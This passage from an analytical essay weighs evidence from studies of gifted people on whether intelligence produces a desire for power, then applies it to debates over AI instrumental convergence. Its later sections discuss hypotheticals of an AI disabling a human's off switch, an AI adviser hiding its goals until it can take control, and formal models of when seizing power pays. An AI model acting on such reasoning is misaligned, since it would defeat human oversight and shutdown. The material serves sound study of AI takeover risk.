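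These findings are evidence against the idea that intelligent people generally avoid politics, but they are weak evidence about the extremely intelligent. Candidates would have a higher average score even if the only difference were that men with very low scores rarely ran. Sweden also has strong parties and little individual campaigning, so politicians might be quite different in a country where candidates must raise money and compete for attention.

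### Does ability level off among top earners?

In Sweden, the very highest positions don't seem to go to the very ablest people, though we might expect them to if intelligence were a major source of power and wealth. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared wages and military test scores for 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

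Cognitive ability also levelled off among men in the most prestigious occupations, though the pattern was weaker. For example, differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023).

Keuschnigg and colleagues suspected that family advantages and luck were responsible. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the model behind this idea, which Denrell and Liu published in 2012. In the model, each success makes the next one more likely, as when a good first job leads to a better second one. A lucky start helps moderately able people much more than extremely able people, who do well anyway. There are so many moderately able people that the lucky ones can outnumber the extremely able at the top.

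However, the levelling-off does not appear in neighbouring countries. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used similar military tests from Finland and measured earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves looked much alike below the best-paid tenth of men. Above that point the Finnish curve became steeper, and 29 percent of men in the top 1 percent of earners had scores in the highest of the nine bands. (The figure is somewhat inflated, because Finnish scores were rising while the boundaries of the bands stayed fixed.)

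Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then extended the work to Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 percent of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners, and ability rose most steeply with income at the very top. Almost none of the men with the lowest scores were top earners, though some men with high scores earned very little.

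Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. One possible reason is that the Finnish earnings included income from a person's own business while the Swedish study used wages, which might matter if the ablest high earners tend to be owners. Until the difference is explained, the Swedish result is weak support for any general claim that intelligence stops mattering near the top.

Earnings are also a poor measure of power. A surgeon may earn more than a mayor, but the mayor controls schools, care for the elderly and a large share of local jobs.

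### Can a leader be too intelligent?

Some psychologists think high intelligence can count against a leader. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) examined how managers' intelligence related to others' views of their leadership. According to EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, they studied 379 mid-level managers in seven multinational companies.

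Up to a point, more intelligent managers got better ratings. Inverse's *Highly Intelligent People Make Terrible Leaders, Say Scientists* reports that the managers' average IQ was 111 and that ratings began to fall with higher IQ at about 120. According to the British Psychological Society, the link between higher IQ and lower ratings was statistically significant by an IQ of 128. The most intelligent managers made less use of approaches that usually work, such as inspiring people and helping them get their tasks done, but they did not bully or neglect their staff more than others did.

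The proposed explanation is that the gap in intelligence between leader and followers matters more than the leader's score. Hollingworth had the same idea about gifted children. *The leadership IQ dilemma*, from the University of Lausanne, where Antonakis works, jokes that very intelligent people can still be seen as good leaders if they find people almost as intelligent to lead.

The ratings came mainly from subordinates and did not measure how well the managers' teams performed. This weakness matters less when the question is who gains power, because people who think a manager is ineffective can block a promotion even if they are wrong. Antonakis expects very intelligent leaders to have less trouble in strategic roles, where others judge them on results.

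A more serious problem is that few of the managers were very intelligent. With an average IQ of 111 and a standard deviation between 10 and 15 points, we would expect only about 17 to 49 of the 379 to score above 128. The way companies promote people could also create the pattern. If a company promotes employees who are either very clever or very good with people, many of its cleverest managers will have been promoted without being good with people, even if the two qualities are unrelated among all employees.

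In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Brown, Wai and Chabris tested the broader claim that ability stops helping, or starts to hurt, above some level. They used four representative studies that followed 48,558 people in total in the United States and Britain, and looked at education, work, health and social life. Higher ability in youth generally went with better outcomes later. The thresholds they found explained less than 1 percent of the variation and did not reappear in the other samples.

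A sample of that size should include about 1,500 people with IQs above 128, so this is much stronger evidence about whether high intelligence is generally a handicap than the study of managers. It doesn't directly contradict that study, though, because a person can be healthy, well paid and highly educated while his subordinates consider him a poor boss. Only about 65 of the 48,558 people would have IQs above 145, too few to say much about the profoundly gifted.

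Adams and colleagues examined whether too much intelligence might hold back Swedish chief executives. They divided the top cognitive band into four groups, each about 1 percent of the population, and found that pay continued to rise with ability in roughly a straight line. But these men were already chief executives, so the comparison would leave out anyone a board had passed over for being too intelligent.

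### Why is the link only modest?

One possible reason is that gifted people don't want powerful posts. Knüpfer suggested in an interview for Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company* that many of the smartest people may not think the pressure and uncertainty are worth the money. The paper he co-wrote gives this idea less support, arguing that such a dislike would have to be implausibly common among able managers to be the explanation.

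The paper's argument is reasonable but not decisive. A man can enjoy running a department of thirty people and have no wish to run a company of ten thousand. Preferences also matter most much earlier, when an able eighteen-year-old chooses medicine or engineering and so leaves the usual route to the top of a company. The large number of doctors in the top cognitive band suggests that this happens often. But a young man who chooses medicine doesn't necessarily dislike power, since he may just find medicine more interesting.

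Another possibility, supported by good evidence, is that selectors mainly reward other qualities. Noncognitive ability had nearly twice the weight of cognitive ability in predicting who became a chief executive, and academics with very high test scores had leadership scores well below those of mayors. If boards and parties want someone who stays calm and gets on with people, intelligence is only one qualification among several. But again, some of the military interview's predictive power may come from ambition.

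Power may also depend on a person's position and on other people's trust, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues. The number of powerful positions does not grow with the number of intelligent people. If every Swede gained 15 IQ points overnight, the country would still have the same number of large companies to run.

For example, heirs who ran family companies scored about 0.27 standard deviations lower on cognitive ability than chief executives of other companies of similar size. They had authority because of who their parents were, and more intelligent outsiders could not have competed for it on equal terms. Pay also seems to go with the position. Large-company executives earned about 12 times as much as the average for men outside the leading professions, and still almost 10 times as much after Adams and colleagues accounted for all three traits.

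All three explanations are probably partly right, but only the first is about the link between intelligence and ambition. On present evidence, selectors' preferences and the shortage of posts clearly limit how many intelligent people gain power. The Swedish data are much less informative about how many want it.

To separate the explanations, researchers could ask people of known ability at twenty-five whether they hoped to run an organisation, then record which posts they applied for, which they were offered and which they refused. If gifted people seldom applied but usually succeeded when they did, their preferences would be the main obstacle. If they applied often and were often rejected, that would point to the selectors, especially if equally keen candidates with higher interview scores got the jobs.

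To measure the effect of position, we would instead need to compare people of similar ability and ambition who got or missed an early post by chance, such as candidates who barely won or barely lost a council seat. If the winners held much more power twenty years later, the seat itself must have helped them. Dal Bó and colleagues' records already contain the candidates, the results and the test scores. No such record exists for chief executives, because the company register lists only the people who were appointed, not others who applied or turned the job down.

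## Are gifted adults satisfied, and does satisfaction end their striving?

Most gifted people never run a large organisation, and one possible reason is that they already have what they want. Most say they are satisfied with their lives. It is harder to tell whether satisfaction has stopped them from wanting more, but the hours they plan to work suggest that contented people can differ a good deal in how hard they try.

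### Goals that can be satisfied

Satisfaction matters to the argument about power because some goals benefit little from more resources past a certain point. A couple who want to raise two children in comfort need a decent income, but ten times as much would do little more for the children. A collector who wants as many paintings as possible can always use more money.

Suppose that someone already has a probability *p* of reaching a goal, and that reaching it is worth *V* to them. Extra resources can't raise the probability above 1, so for this goal they are worth at most

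(1 − *p*)*V*.

If the couple already have a 95 percent chance of giving their children the life they hoped for, more money can raise that chance by at most five percentage points. A promotion that takes one of them away every weekend would probably lower it by more than that. The collector never reaches the point where more money can add so little, because no number of paintings completes the collection.

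A ceiling still leaves some reasons to acquire more. The couple would take extra money for the last 5 percent if they didn't have to give anything up for it, and a parent whose children have grown up may turn to another goal, such as standing for the council. But someone who has nearly met their main goals, and would have to give up something they value to get more, has little reason to seek wealth or power. If most gifted adults are in that position, it would help explain why so few of them seem to pursue power, even if intelligence has no effect on ambition.

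### How satisfied are gifted adults?

SMPY's surveys of its members at about age fifty included several standard questionnaires. On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, people rate five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", from 1 to 7. Other scales covered how often members had felt happy in the past four weeks, whether they saw their lives as purposeful, and how well they thought they could cope with problems.

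Members scored high on all of these. Men and women in all four groups averaged in the top quarter on several measures, compared with published norms. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell reported that life satisfaction in the two 1970s groups was higher than 94 percent of the scale's normative values, which are averages for different groups of people. The typical member was therefore not necessarily happier than 94 percent of Americans.

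Unhappy members may also have been less likely to reply. About 30 percent did not take part. If they were one standard deviation less satisfied than those who did, the true average would be about 0.3 standard deviations below the reported one, which would move an average at the 75th percentile of ordinary people down to about the 64th. The missing replies may therefore make gifted adults look happier than they are, but they probably don't hide widespread misery.

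Population studies also give little support to the idea that high intelligence makes people unhappy. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* found no general handicap from high ability, but it covered many outcomes besides health, so it is only indirect evidence about mental illness. *Bright, but allergic and neurotic?* summarises more direct evidence that more intelligent people tended to have better mental and physical health, even after researchers allowed for education and social position.

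Some evidence points the other way. *Crisis of Meaning and Subjective Well-Being* (Vötter, 2019) describes an earlier study in which adults with very high IQs had a disproportionate risk of a crisis of meaning, a painful sense that life lacks meaning, while adults with outstanding academic records mostly felt fulfilled. Vötter's own high-IQ group had only 100 people, and adults who volunteer for a study of giftedness may include many who feel that they have wasted their gifts. SMPY's researchers, by contrast, identified talent-search members as children and tried to follow all of them. Achievement may also do more than a high IQ to make life feel worthwhile, and many SMPY members have both.

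#### Equal satisfaction in different lives

SMPY found no significant differences between men and women in life satisfaction, well-being, or satisfaction with their careers and relationships. Yet the men earned more and worked longer hours, while the women spent more time on their families and households. Over the previous fifteen years, women in the doctoral group had averaged 52 hours a week on family and household, compared with 40 for the men. Among the profoundly gifted, women averaged about 41 hours and men about 34.

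People of similar ability can evidently be content with quite different careers and personal incomes. Their contentment is weaker evidence that money doesn't matter to them, because the men and women had similar household incomes. Among married members of the top 1 percent group, the median household income was $198,000 for men and $190,000 for women. The median income was $100,000 for the women's husbands and $26,000 for the men's wives.

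### Does a successful career come at a price?

Gifted people might turn down powerful jobs because they expect the jobs to make them ill or lonely. Sigmund Freud described patients who fell ill just as a long-held wish came true, and called them "wrecked by success". In *Wrecked by Success?*, Kell, McCabe, Lubinski and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens often.

They began with 1,826 SMPY members from the three groups chosen in childhood. In each group, they classed the quarter of men and the quarter of women with the highest personal incomes as exceptionally successful. A profoundly gifted man had to earn at least $320,000 to qualify, and a profoundly gifted woman $200,000.

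In every group, successful men and women scored higher than less successful ones on all four measures of well-being. Nine of these 24 differences were statistically significant. Successful members also rated their own health higher and had lower rates of most of the 44 medical conditions on the survey. Both the successful and the less successful were very happy with their relationships, rating them above 6 out of 7 on average.

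A few results went the other way. Successful members were slightly more likely to drink in most groups, and successful women in the top 1 percent group were more likely to have divorced. But when Kell and colleagues repeated the comparison with 496 of the former doctoral students, the successful again scored higher on all eight measures of well-being, and seven of the differences were significant.

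These results don't prove that success makes people happier. Healthy, cheerful people may find it easier to build a career, and SMPY had no comparable health records from before its members' careers took off. Some successful members could have started out healthier than their peers and lost part of that lead. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kell also cautioned that success involves more than money. Since income is a poor measure of power, the results may not apply to ministers or generals.

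Still, gifted people who avoid lucrative careers for fear of ruining their lives are probably mistaken. The results also count against the simplest version of the ceiling idea, that everyone above a comfortable income is equally content. Even the less successful men in the doctoral group had a median income of $130,000, yet the higher earners were somewhat more satisfied. Ambition may matter less than income, since it was only weakly related to life satisfaction in Terman's group.

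### What did Terman's participants say in old age?

In 1972, when the men in Terman's study were about 62, they rated how important several goals had been in their plans as young adults and how successfully they had reached them. About a quarter of the original group had dropped out by then. *Sources of Life Satisfactions of the Terman Gifted Men* (Sears, 1977) reports that joy in living, one of the goals they rated, had not been a major goal for the men, but they felt they had had a lot of it. Satisfaction can therefore come partly from things that were not among people's main goals.

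Sears combined the two ratings into a single score. If *A* is the importance of a goal, from 1 to 4, and *S* is success in reaching it, from 1 to 5, the score is

*AS* − (*A* − *S*).

The average score for joy in living was 13 out of a possible 21. A man could score 13 by rating its importance 3 and his success 4, or by rating them 2 and 5. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the men wanted joy and mostly found it, or hardly looked for it and found plenty.

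For overall satisfaction, Sears averaged the success ratings for five areas of life, giving more weight to areas that had mattered more in a man's early plans:

overall satisfaction = (*A*₁*S*₁ + … + *A*₅*S*₅) / (*A*₁ + … + *A*₅).

This is a sensible way to measure whether people got what they wanted, but it relies on their memory of what they wanted forty years earlier. Suppose a man remembers his career as vitally important (4) and rates his success in it 3, while he remembers joy in living as unimportant (1) and rates his success in it 5. With just these two areas, his overall score is 3.4. If he has come to believe that his career never mattered much and gives it a 1 instead, his score rises to 4.0, although nothing else about his life has changed.

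Sears and Barbee (1977) studied the women's satisfaction using their ratings of their own success in six areas: occupational success, family life, friendships, cultural life, service to society and joy in living. Wealth and influence were not separate areas. A woman who had wanted to run a city and never had the chance could have recorded her disappointment only under a broader area, such as work or service.

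#### Did disappointment fade?

Holahan, Holahan and Wonacott (1999) had better evidence on whether people come to terms with falling short, because they compared answers from different decades. They studied 383 of Terman's participants, who had been asked at an average age of 49 whether they had lived up to their intellectual abilities. Eleven years later, those who felt they had were more satisfied with their occupational success, family lives and joy in living. Three decades after the original question, they were also more satisfied with life overall and less likely to say they would choose differently if they could live it again.

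Some participants who felt at 49 that they had failed apparently still felt that way at 80, which suggests that not everyone had lowered their standards to match what they had achieved. But temperament could also explain this, since someone who judges himself harshly in middle age will probably do so in old age too.

Holahan also measured the gap between the importance of participants' early goals and their satisfaction at about age 61. This comparison has the same weakness as Sears's, because participants rated their early goals from memory.

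### Have satisfied people stopped trying?

Satisfied people may have reached their goals and stopped wanting more. They may instead have lowered their goals to what they could achieve, like a physicist who once hoped for a Nobel Prize and now says he only ever wanted to work in a good department. Or they may still be striving for more and enjoying it. Researchers can't tell these groups apart with a satisfaction questionnaire, because people in all three could truthfully say that their lives are close to ideal.

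To find out whether people have lowered their goals, researchers need a record of what they wanted when they were young. SMPY has one for the doctoral group, whose members cared more about opportunities to lead at 35 than at 25, so they had evidently not given up that goal. However, most careers are still rising at 35, and people may lower their hopes only after being passed over for several promotions.

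SMPY members who completed the survey at fifty could take a $20 gift card or donate the same amount to help gifted children from poor families attend summer courses. About two-thirds of the 1970s groups and 70 percent of the younger groups chose to donate. This is only slight evidence that money had stopped mattering much to them, because $20 is very little to someone earning $150,000, and a person can donate it and still fight hard for a promotion.

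Working hours are a better test of whether effort has ended. SMPY asked members how many hours a week they planned to spend on work and career development in each of the next three five-year periods. In the 1970s groups, planned hours declined, and they declined more steeply in the older group, whose plans ran to about age 68, compared with about 63 for the younger group. Both groups were highly satisfied, so the difference seems to reflect approaching retirement more than contentment.

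In both 1970s groups, men planned to work longer hours than women in all three periods, although the two sexes were about equally satisfied. Among the profoundly gifted, the gap in planned hours was smaller than in the past. Equally satisfied people can therefore differ in how much they intend to work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that satisfaction by itself ends striving.

Having goals also seems to be linked to well-being after most careers are over. In a 1982 survey of Terman's participants, then aged 65 to 75, goals concerning autonomy, involvement and achievement helped predict health and psychological well-being, partly through how active people were. Good health makes it easier to have plans, so the influence probably runs both ways. Still, the findings are more consistent with people enjoying striving than with people being content because they have run out of aims.

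The data can't show whether a particular satisfied person has reached a goal or lowered it. Planned hours also don't show why people intend to work, and some may keep working only because their pensions are too small. The averages could hide a real effect of contentment if, within each sex, the most satisfied members plan to cut back the most. SMPY researchers could check this by comparing each member's satisfaction at fifty with their planned hours, and then with how long they went on working.

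## Do these lives count against instrumental convergence?

The lives of gifted people are good evidence that intelligence does not by itself make people want power. They are much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which depends on how much an agent would gain from power and what it would have to give up or risk to get it. No gifted person has ever been able to overpower everyone else, so nobody knows what one would do if they could.

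### Does intelligence come with a drive to dominate?

LeCun made the argument from human examples with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolutionary past, when intelligence helped primates gain rank and reproduce. To them, intelligence is like horns in that it gives an animal a means to pursue its goals but doesn't create a wish to dominate. They argue that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so the intelligence of AI systems can serve whatever goals people set.

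LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest.

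The elephant example is a good one because males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain why the males fight. The weak correlation between ambition and mental ability in people also fits this view. The remark about powerful people is less convincing, since the very smartest are rare in any large group, and Swedish politicians and chief executives scored well above average in mental ability.

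But Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. The claim that intelligence can serve any goal is close to his orthogonality thesis, and he expects machines to seek power because it would help them achieve whatever other goals they had. An agent can seek power for that reason without any wish to dominate. Similarly, people who put down ant poison because they want a clean kitchen have no instinct to kill ants and probably get no pleasure from it.

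#### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave this reply in a Facebook discussion of the article, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance that the human interferes, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even if it has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

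Zador and LeCun objected that a real robot would face other costs, and a slightly fuller version of the problem shows where they and Russell disagree. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, and let *ε* be the chance that the human switches it off. Let *δ* be the chance that people stop the robot because it pressed the button, and *c* a penalty for harming humans that the designers built into its goal. The robot expects 1 − *ε* if it leaves the button alone and 1 − *δ* − *c* if it presses it, so it will press only if

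*ε* > *δ* + *c*.

Russell's example sets both *δ* and *c* to zero. Zador argued that *δ* would be large, because people would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He added that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that people also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

LeCun relied mainly on *c*. He thought that giving a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards would be as stupid as building a car without brakes, and that designers could correct mistakes as they appeared. Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his own point, because the company had given a powerful system the wrong goal. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that the dispute came down to whether people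 can make the goals of AI systems match their own well enough, a question that the lives of gifted people can't settle.

LeCun also argued against convergence itself. He said that goals adopted as a means to something else drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in goals do, and he offered as evidence that orangutans don't try to dominate. But an orangutan has little to gain from dominance. It lives mostly alone, so it has no group whose obedience would bring it food, and any fight could injure it. We would expect an agent in that position not to seek power even if instrumental convergence were true.

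### Why don't brilliant advisers take over?

LeCun later wrote on social media that politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, yet the leader makes the decisions and most of the staff don't want the leader's job. He expects designers to make AI systems like these staff. He argues that the drive to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species with hierarchies, and that some people have much more of this drive than others, whatever their intelligence.

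He is probably right about what most advisers want. An economist who advises a finance minister may love the work and dread giving speeches. But other things also keep advisers from taking power. The police would arrest one who tried to seize the minister's powers by force. Leaders choose staff who seem loyal, which makes advisers a poor sample of intelligent people. An adviser who cares about a policy can often persuade the minister to adopt it, and so has less need of the minister's job.

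The comparison also assumes that the adviser and the leader have no serious conflict. An adviser who shares the leader's goals has no reason to take over, but people who worry about AI have in mind cases where the goals differ. An adviser with different goals might hide them and become so useful that the leader hands over more and more decisions. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, when the post seemed mainly administrative, and used its control over appointments to build a following.

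Few advisers resemble Stalin, but his rise shows that a person can serve in a subordinate role for years without being content with it. To build the kind of adviser LeCun describes, designers would need a way to tell an AI that doesn't want the leader's job from one that is waiting for a chance to take it.

### If physicists don't run the world, why would AI?

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, considers a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. He points out that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by that definition. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and "the physicists are not running the world". Patel suspects that extreme power is more closely related to height than to this skill.

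The guess about height looks wrong for Swedish chief executives, since cognitive ability had more than twice the weight of height in predicting who became one. Besides intelligence, a successful politician needs charisma, a tolerance for risk and a desire for the job. Few people of any profession have all of these, so the absence of physicists from high office doesn't show that intelligence contributes little to power.

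Patel has a better argument about where power comes from. A president can command an army because millions of people consider the government legitimate, and a physicist can't get that authority just by being intelligent. AI systems are improving mainly at economically valuable tasks such as coding, so Patel doubts that their intelligence will translate directly into power. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives. But he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and finds this more plausible than a single AI outthinking everyone.

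A reader replied to Patel that AI need not have the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses as people. Someone who is great at physics or politics may be hopeless at the other, but one AI system could know both and run as thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals. The copies would not need charisma to cooperate with each other. They would still need people's cooperation for as long as people ran the power stations and data centres, so Patel's point about trust would still partly apply.

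All this concerns who gets power. Physicists don't run the world, perhaps because they prefer physics, because voters prefer other people, or both. Patel's argument doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

### A strong claim and a conditional claim

People on both sides often confuse two claims about intelligence and power. The strong claim is that intelligence itself produces a desire for power. The conditional claim is that agents will tend to pursue power if their goals are hard to meet and they can get power easily, because it is useful to them.

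The lives of gifted people weigh heavily against the strong claim that intelligence produces a desire for power. Ambition barely rises with mental ability in large samples. Profoundly gifted men didn't work longer hours than other men in the top 1 percent. The future leaders among SMPY's doctoral students didn't put power ahead of other values any more than their classmates did. If the strong claim were true, at least some of these comparisons should have shown a clear effect.

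The same results barely test the conditional claim. Suppose an ordinary person who tried to take over the world would have a one in a trillion chance of success, and a genius would have a thousand times that chance. The genius's chance would still be only one in a billion, so neither should try. A study of both would then find no relation between intelligence and attempts at world domination, even if both would gladly accept an offer to rule the world.

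Smaller prizes provide a slightly better test, because intelligent people can get them more easily than others can. The most able Swedish men were several times as likely as others to run a large company, but for each one who ran a company of any size, more than five were doctors or engineers. Many evidently preferred other careers to the power within their reach. This is modest evidence against the idea that easier access to power is enough to make people pursue it.

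The conditional claim also has a weakness, because its defenders can explain every unambitious genius by saying that the drawbacks of seeking power were too great or the benefits too small. To make the claim testable, they would have to estimate those drawbacks and benefits before seeing what people do.

### Does an agent pursue whatever would be useful?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.

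Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks control of the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

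He is surely right that scruples hold people back, but it is harder to say how much, because people who consider seizing great power nearly always face a high risk of failure, which could also deter them. Human restraint shows that an intelligent agent can have goals that make it turn down power, but not that a machine would have such goals.

#### Can a theorem fill the gap?

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals would give an agent reason to keep power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem relies on counting. Suppose a robot can either shut down or stay on and choose one of three rooms. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on three times out of four.

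Thorstad objects that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of nine harmless states where the robot counts sheep and that it can never leave, nine of the twelve outcomes lie in Dreamland. The same reasoning then predicts that the robot will go there three times out of four. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make robots harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible robot would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, then counting outcomes is not a good guide to what the robot would do.

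He also doubts that goals are anything like random draws. A man who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Thinking of more crimes he could have committed doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his actions come from his upbringing and character, not from a random choice among everything he could do. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it has less force against Russell's coffee robot, whose goal is given from the start.

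#### Biases, not guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an AI's desires might be random and asks what would follow. He begins by noting that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources with much smaller drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer seems only partly right. Greater ability can't remove a distaste for business, but it can reduce the time needed to make a billion dollars and the risk of failure. Those reductions would matter to agents with very different desires.

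Gallow then calculates what a perfectly rational agent with random desires would choose. Between any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose an option with predictable results. An unpredictable option's expected value tends to be middling because it averages over many outcomes, some good and some bad. A predictable option is more often either the best or the worst available. In one of his examples, the chances of choosing the three options are 38, 33 and 29 percent, rather than about 33 percent each.

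He finds two more biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but none towards survival, resources or better technology as such. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic problem that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

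### What changes when near-absolute power is within reach?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra options extend in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

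Real choices are rarely so simple, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that without more information about an agent's goals, no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which of the two the agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares an agent that is easy to please with one that is hard to please.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The easy-to-please agent values three of them at 1 and one at 0, while the hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and three at 0. Each can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the value each agent can expect.

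| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome | Guarantee any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad result, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good result. They disagree about which of the first two positions is more useful, so we can't predict what either will do just from knowing that both want "power".

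The last column is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent in Tarsney's model could do better, whatever its goals. The hard-to-please agent would double its expected value by gaining absolute power instead of its best alternative. The easy-to-please agent can already avoid the only outcome it dislikes, so it would gain nothing from absolute power and would not give up or risk anything to get it.

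Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless their prospects are already very good or the costs of seeking power are very high. It predicts much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power, and seeking power is risky and can rule out a quiet private life. The gifted people in the studies all lived under these latter conditions.

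Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets an agent care about how it gets something, so an agent might dislike taking power as much as it likes the results. In Tarsney's main results, an agent cares only about the state it ends up in. Gallow's description fits people better because they care about both, as Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank illustrates. Which description fits an AI depends on how people train it.

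Having power in Tarsney's sense also needn't leave anyone else with less. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all would happily accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't defer to each other.

### When is seeking power worth the risk?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". But an agent deciding whether to seize power also has to consider how good its life is without that power, how bad failure would be, and what it would have to do to gain it.

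Let *B* be the value of the agent's best option that doesn't involve seizing power, *T* the value of having seized it, and *F* the value of having tried and failed. Let *I* be how much the agent dislikes the things it would have to do, such as lying or killing. If the chance of success is *s*, and we count *I* only when the attempt succeeds, trying is worthwhile when

*s*(*T* − *I*) + (1 − *s*)*F* > *B*.

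A contented surgeon might value her present life at 90, supreme power at 95 and prison, if she fails to seize power, at 0. If she has no scruples, she should try only if her chance of success is above about 95 percent. If scruples cost her 10 points, she shouldn't try even if success is certain, because power would then be worth only 85 to her. A desperate exile with no scruples, who values power and prison as she does but his present life at 20, should try if his chance is above about 21 percent.

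Most SMPY members resemble the surgeon. They are satisfied with their lives and have practically no chance of seizing supreme power. The inequality predicts that they won't try, whether they would love or hate having such power, so we can't infer which from the fact that they don't try.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point using an ordinary goal, her wish for some good romance. Taking over the universe might help her get it, but would be so difficult and take so many resources that the idea is "entirely laughable for almost any human goal". She accepts that taking over would probably be easier for an AI, but asks whether it would be easy enough to become the AI's best plan.

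The classic argument for an AI takeover assumes that the AI would almost certainly succeed, so the possibility of failure hardly matters. It also assumes that the AI has many routes to power, so it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. If either assumption is weakened, the conclusion becomes much less secure. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make one paperclip might already be 99.9 percent sure that it has done so. Taking over the world to check again could raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a 1 percent risk that people would destroy the paperclip in response would make the plan a bad one.

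An agent also has to think of the plan and care about results far enough in the future. Someone who wants coffee in the next five minutes would not be helped by a takeover that takes a month.

### Convergence on a small scale

People do pursue some of the same means for very different ends. A woman who wants to protect a forest and a man who wants to build a casino in it will both need money, lawyers and allies on the local council. Parents with different hopes for their children nearly all want them to learn to read. Money is perhaps the clearest case, since most people want some of it and few want it for its own sake.

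The lives of gifted people contain examples too. Von Neumann's government connections helped him get funding for his computer. Many of SMPY's doctoral students cared more about leading at 35 than they had at 25, and by 35 they may have needed a laboratory and staff.

This is evidence for the modest version of convergence, that people with different goals seek the same useful things. It gives little support to the idea that they want as much of those things as they can get. The forest campaigner may stop raising money once she has won her case, and most people who learn to read don't go on to get a doctorate.

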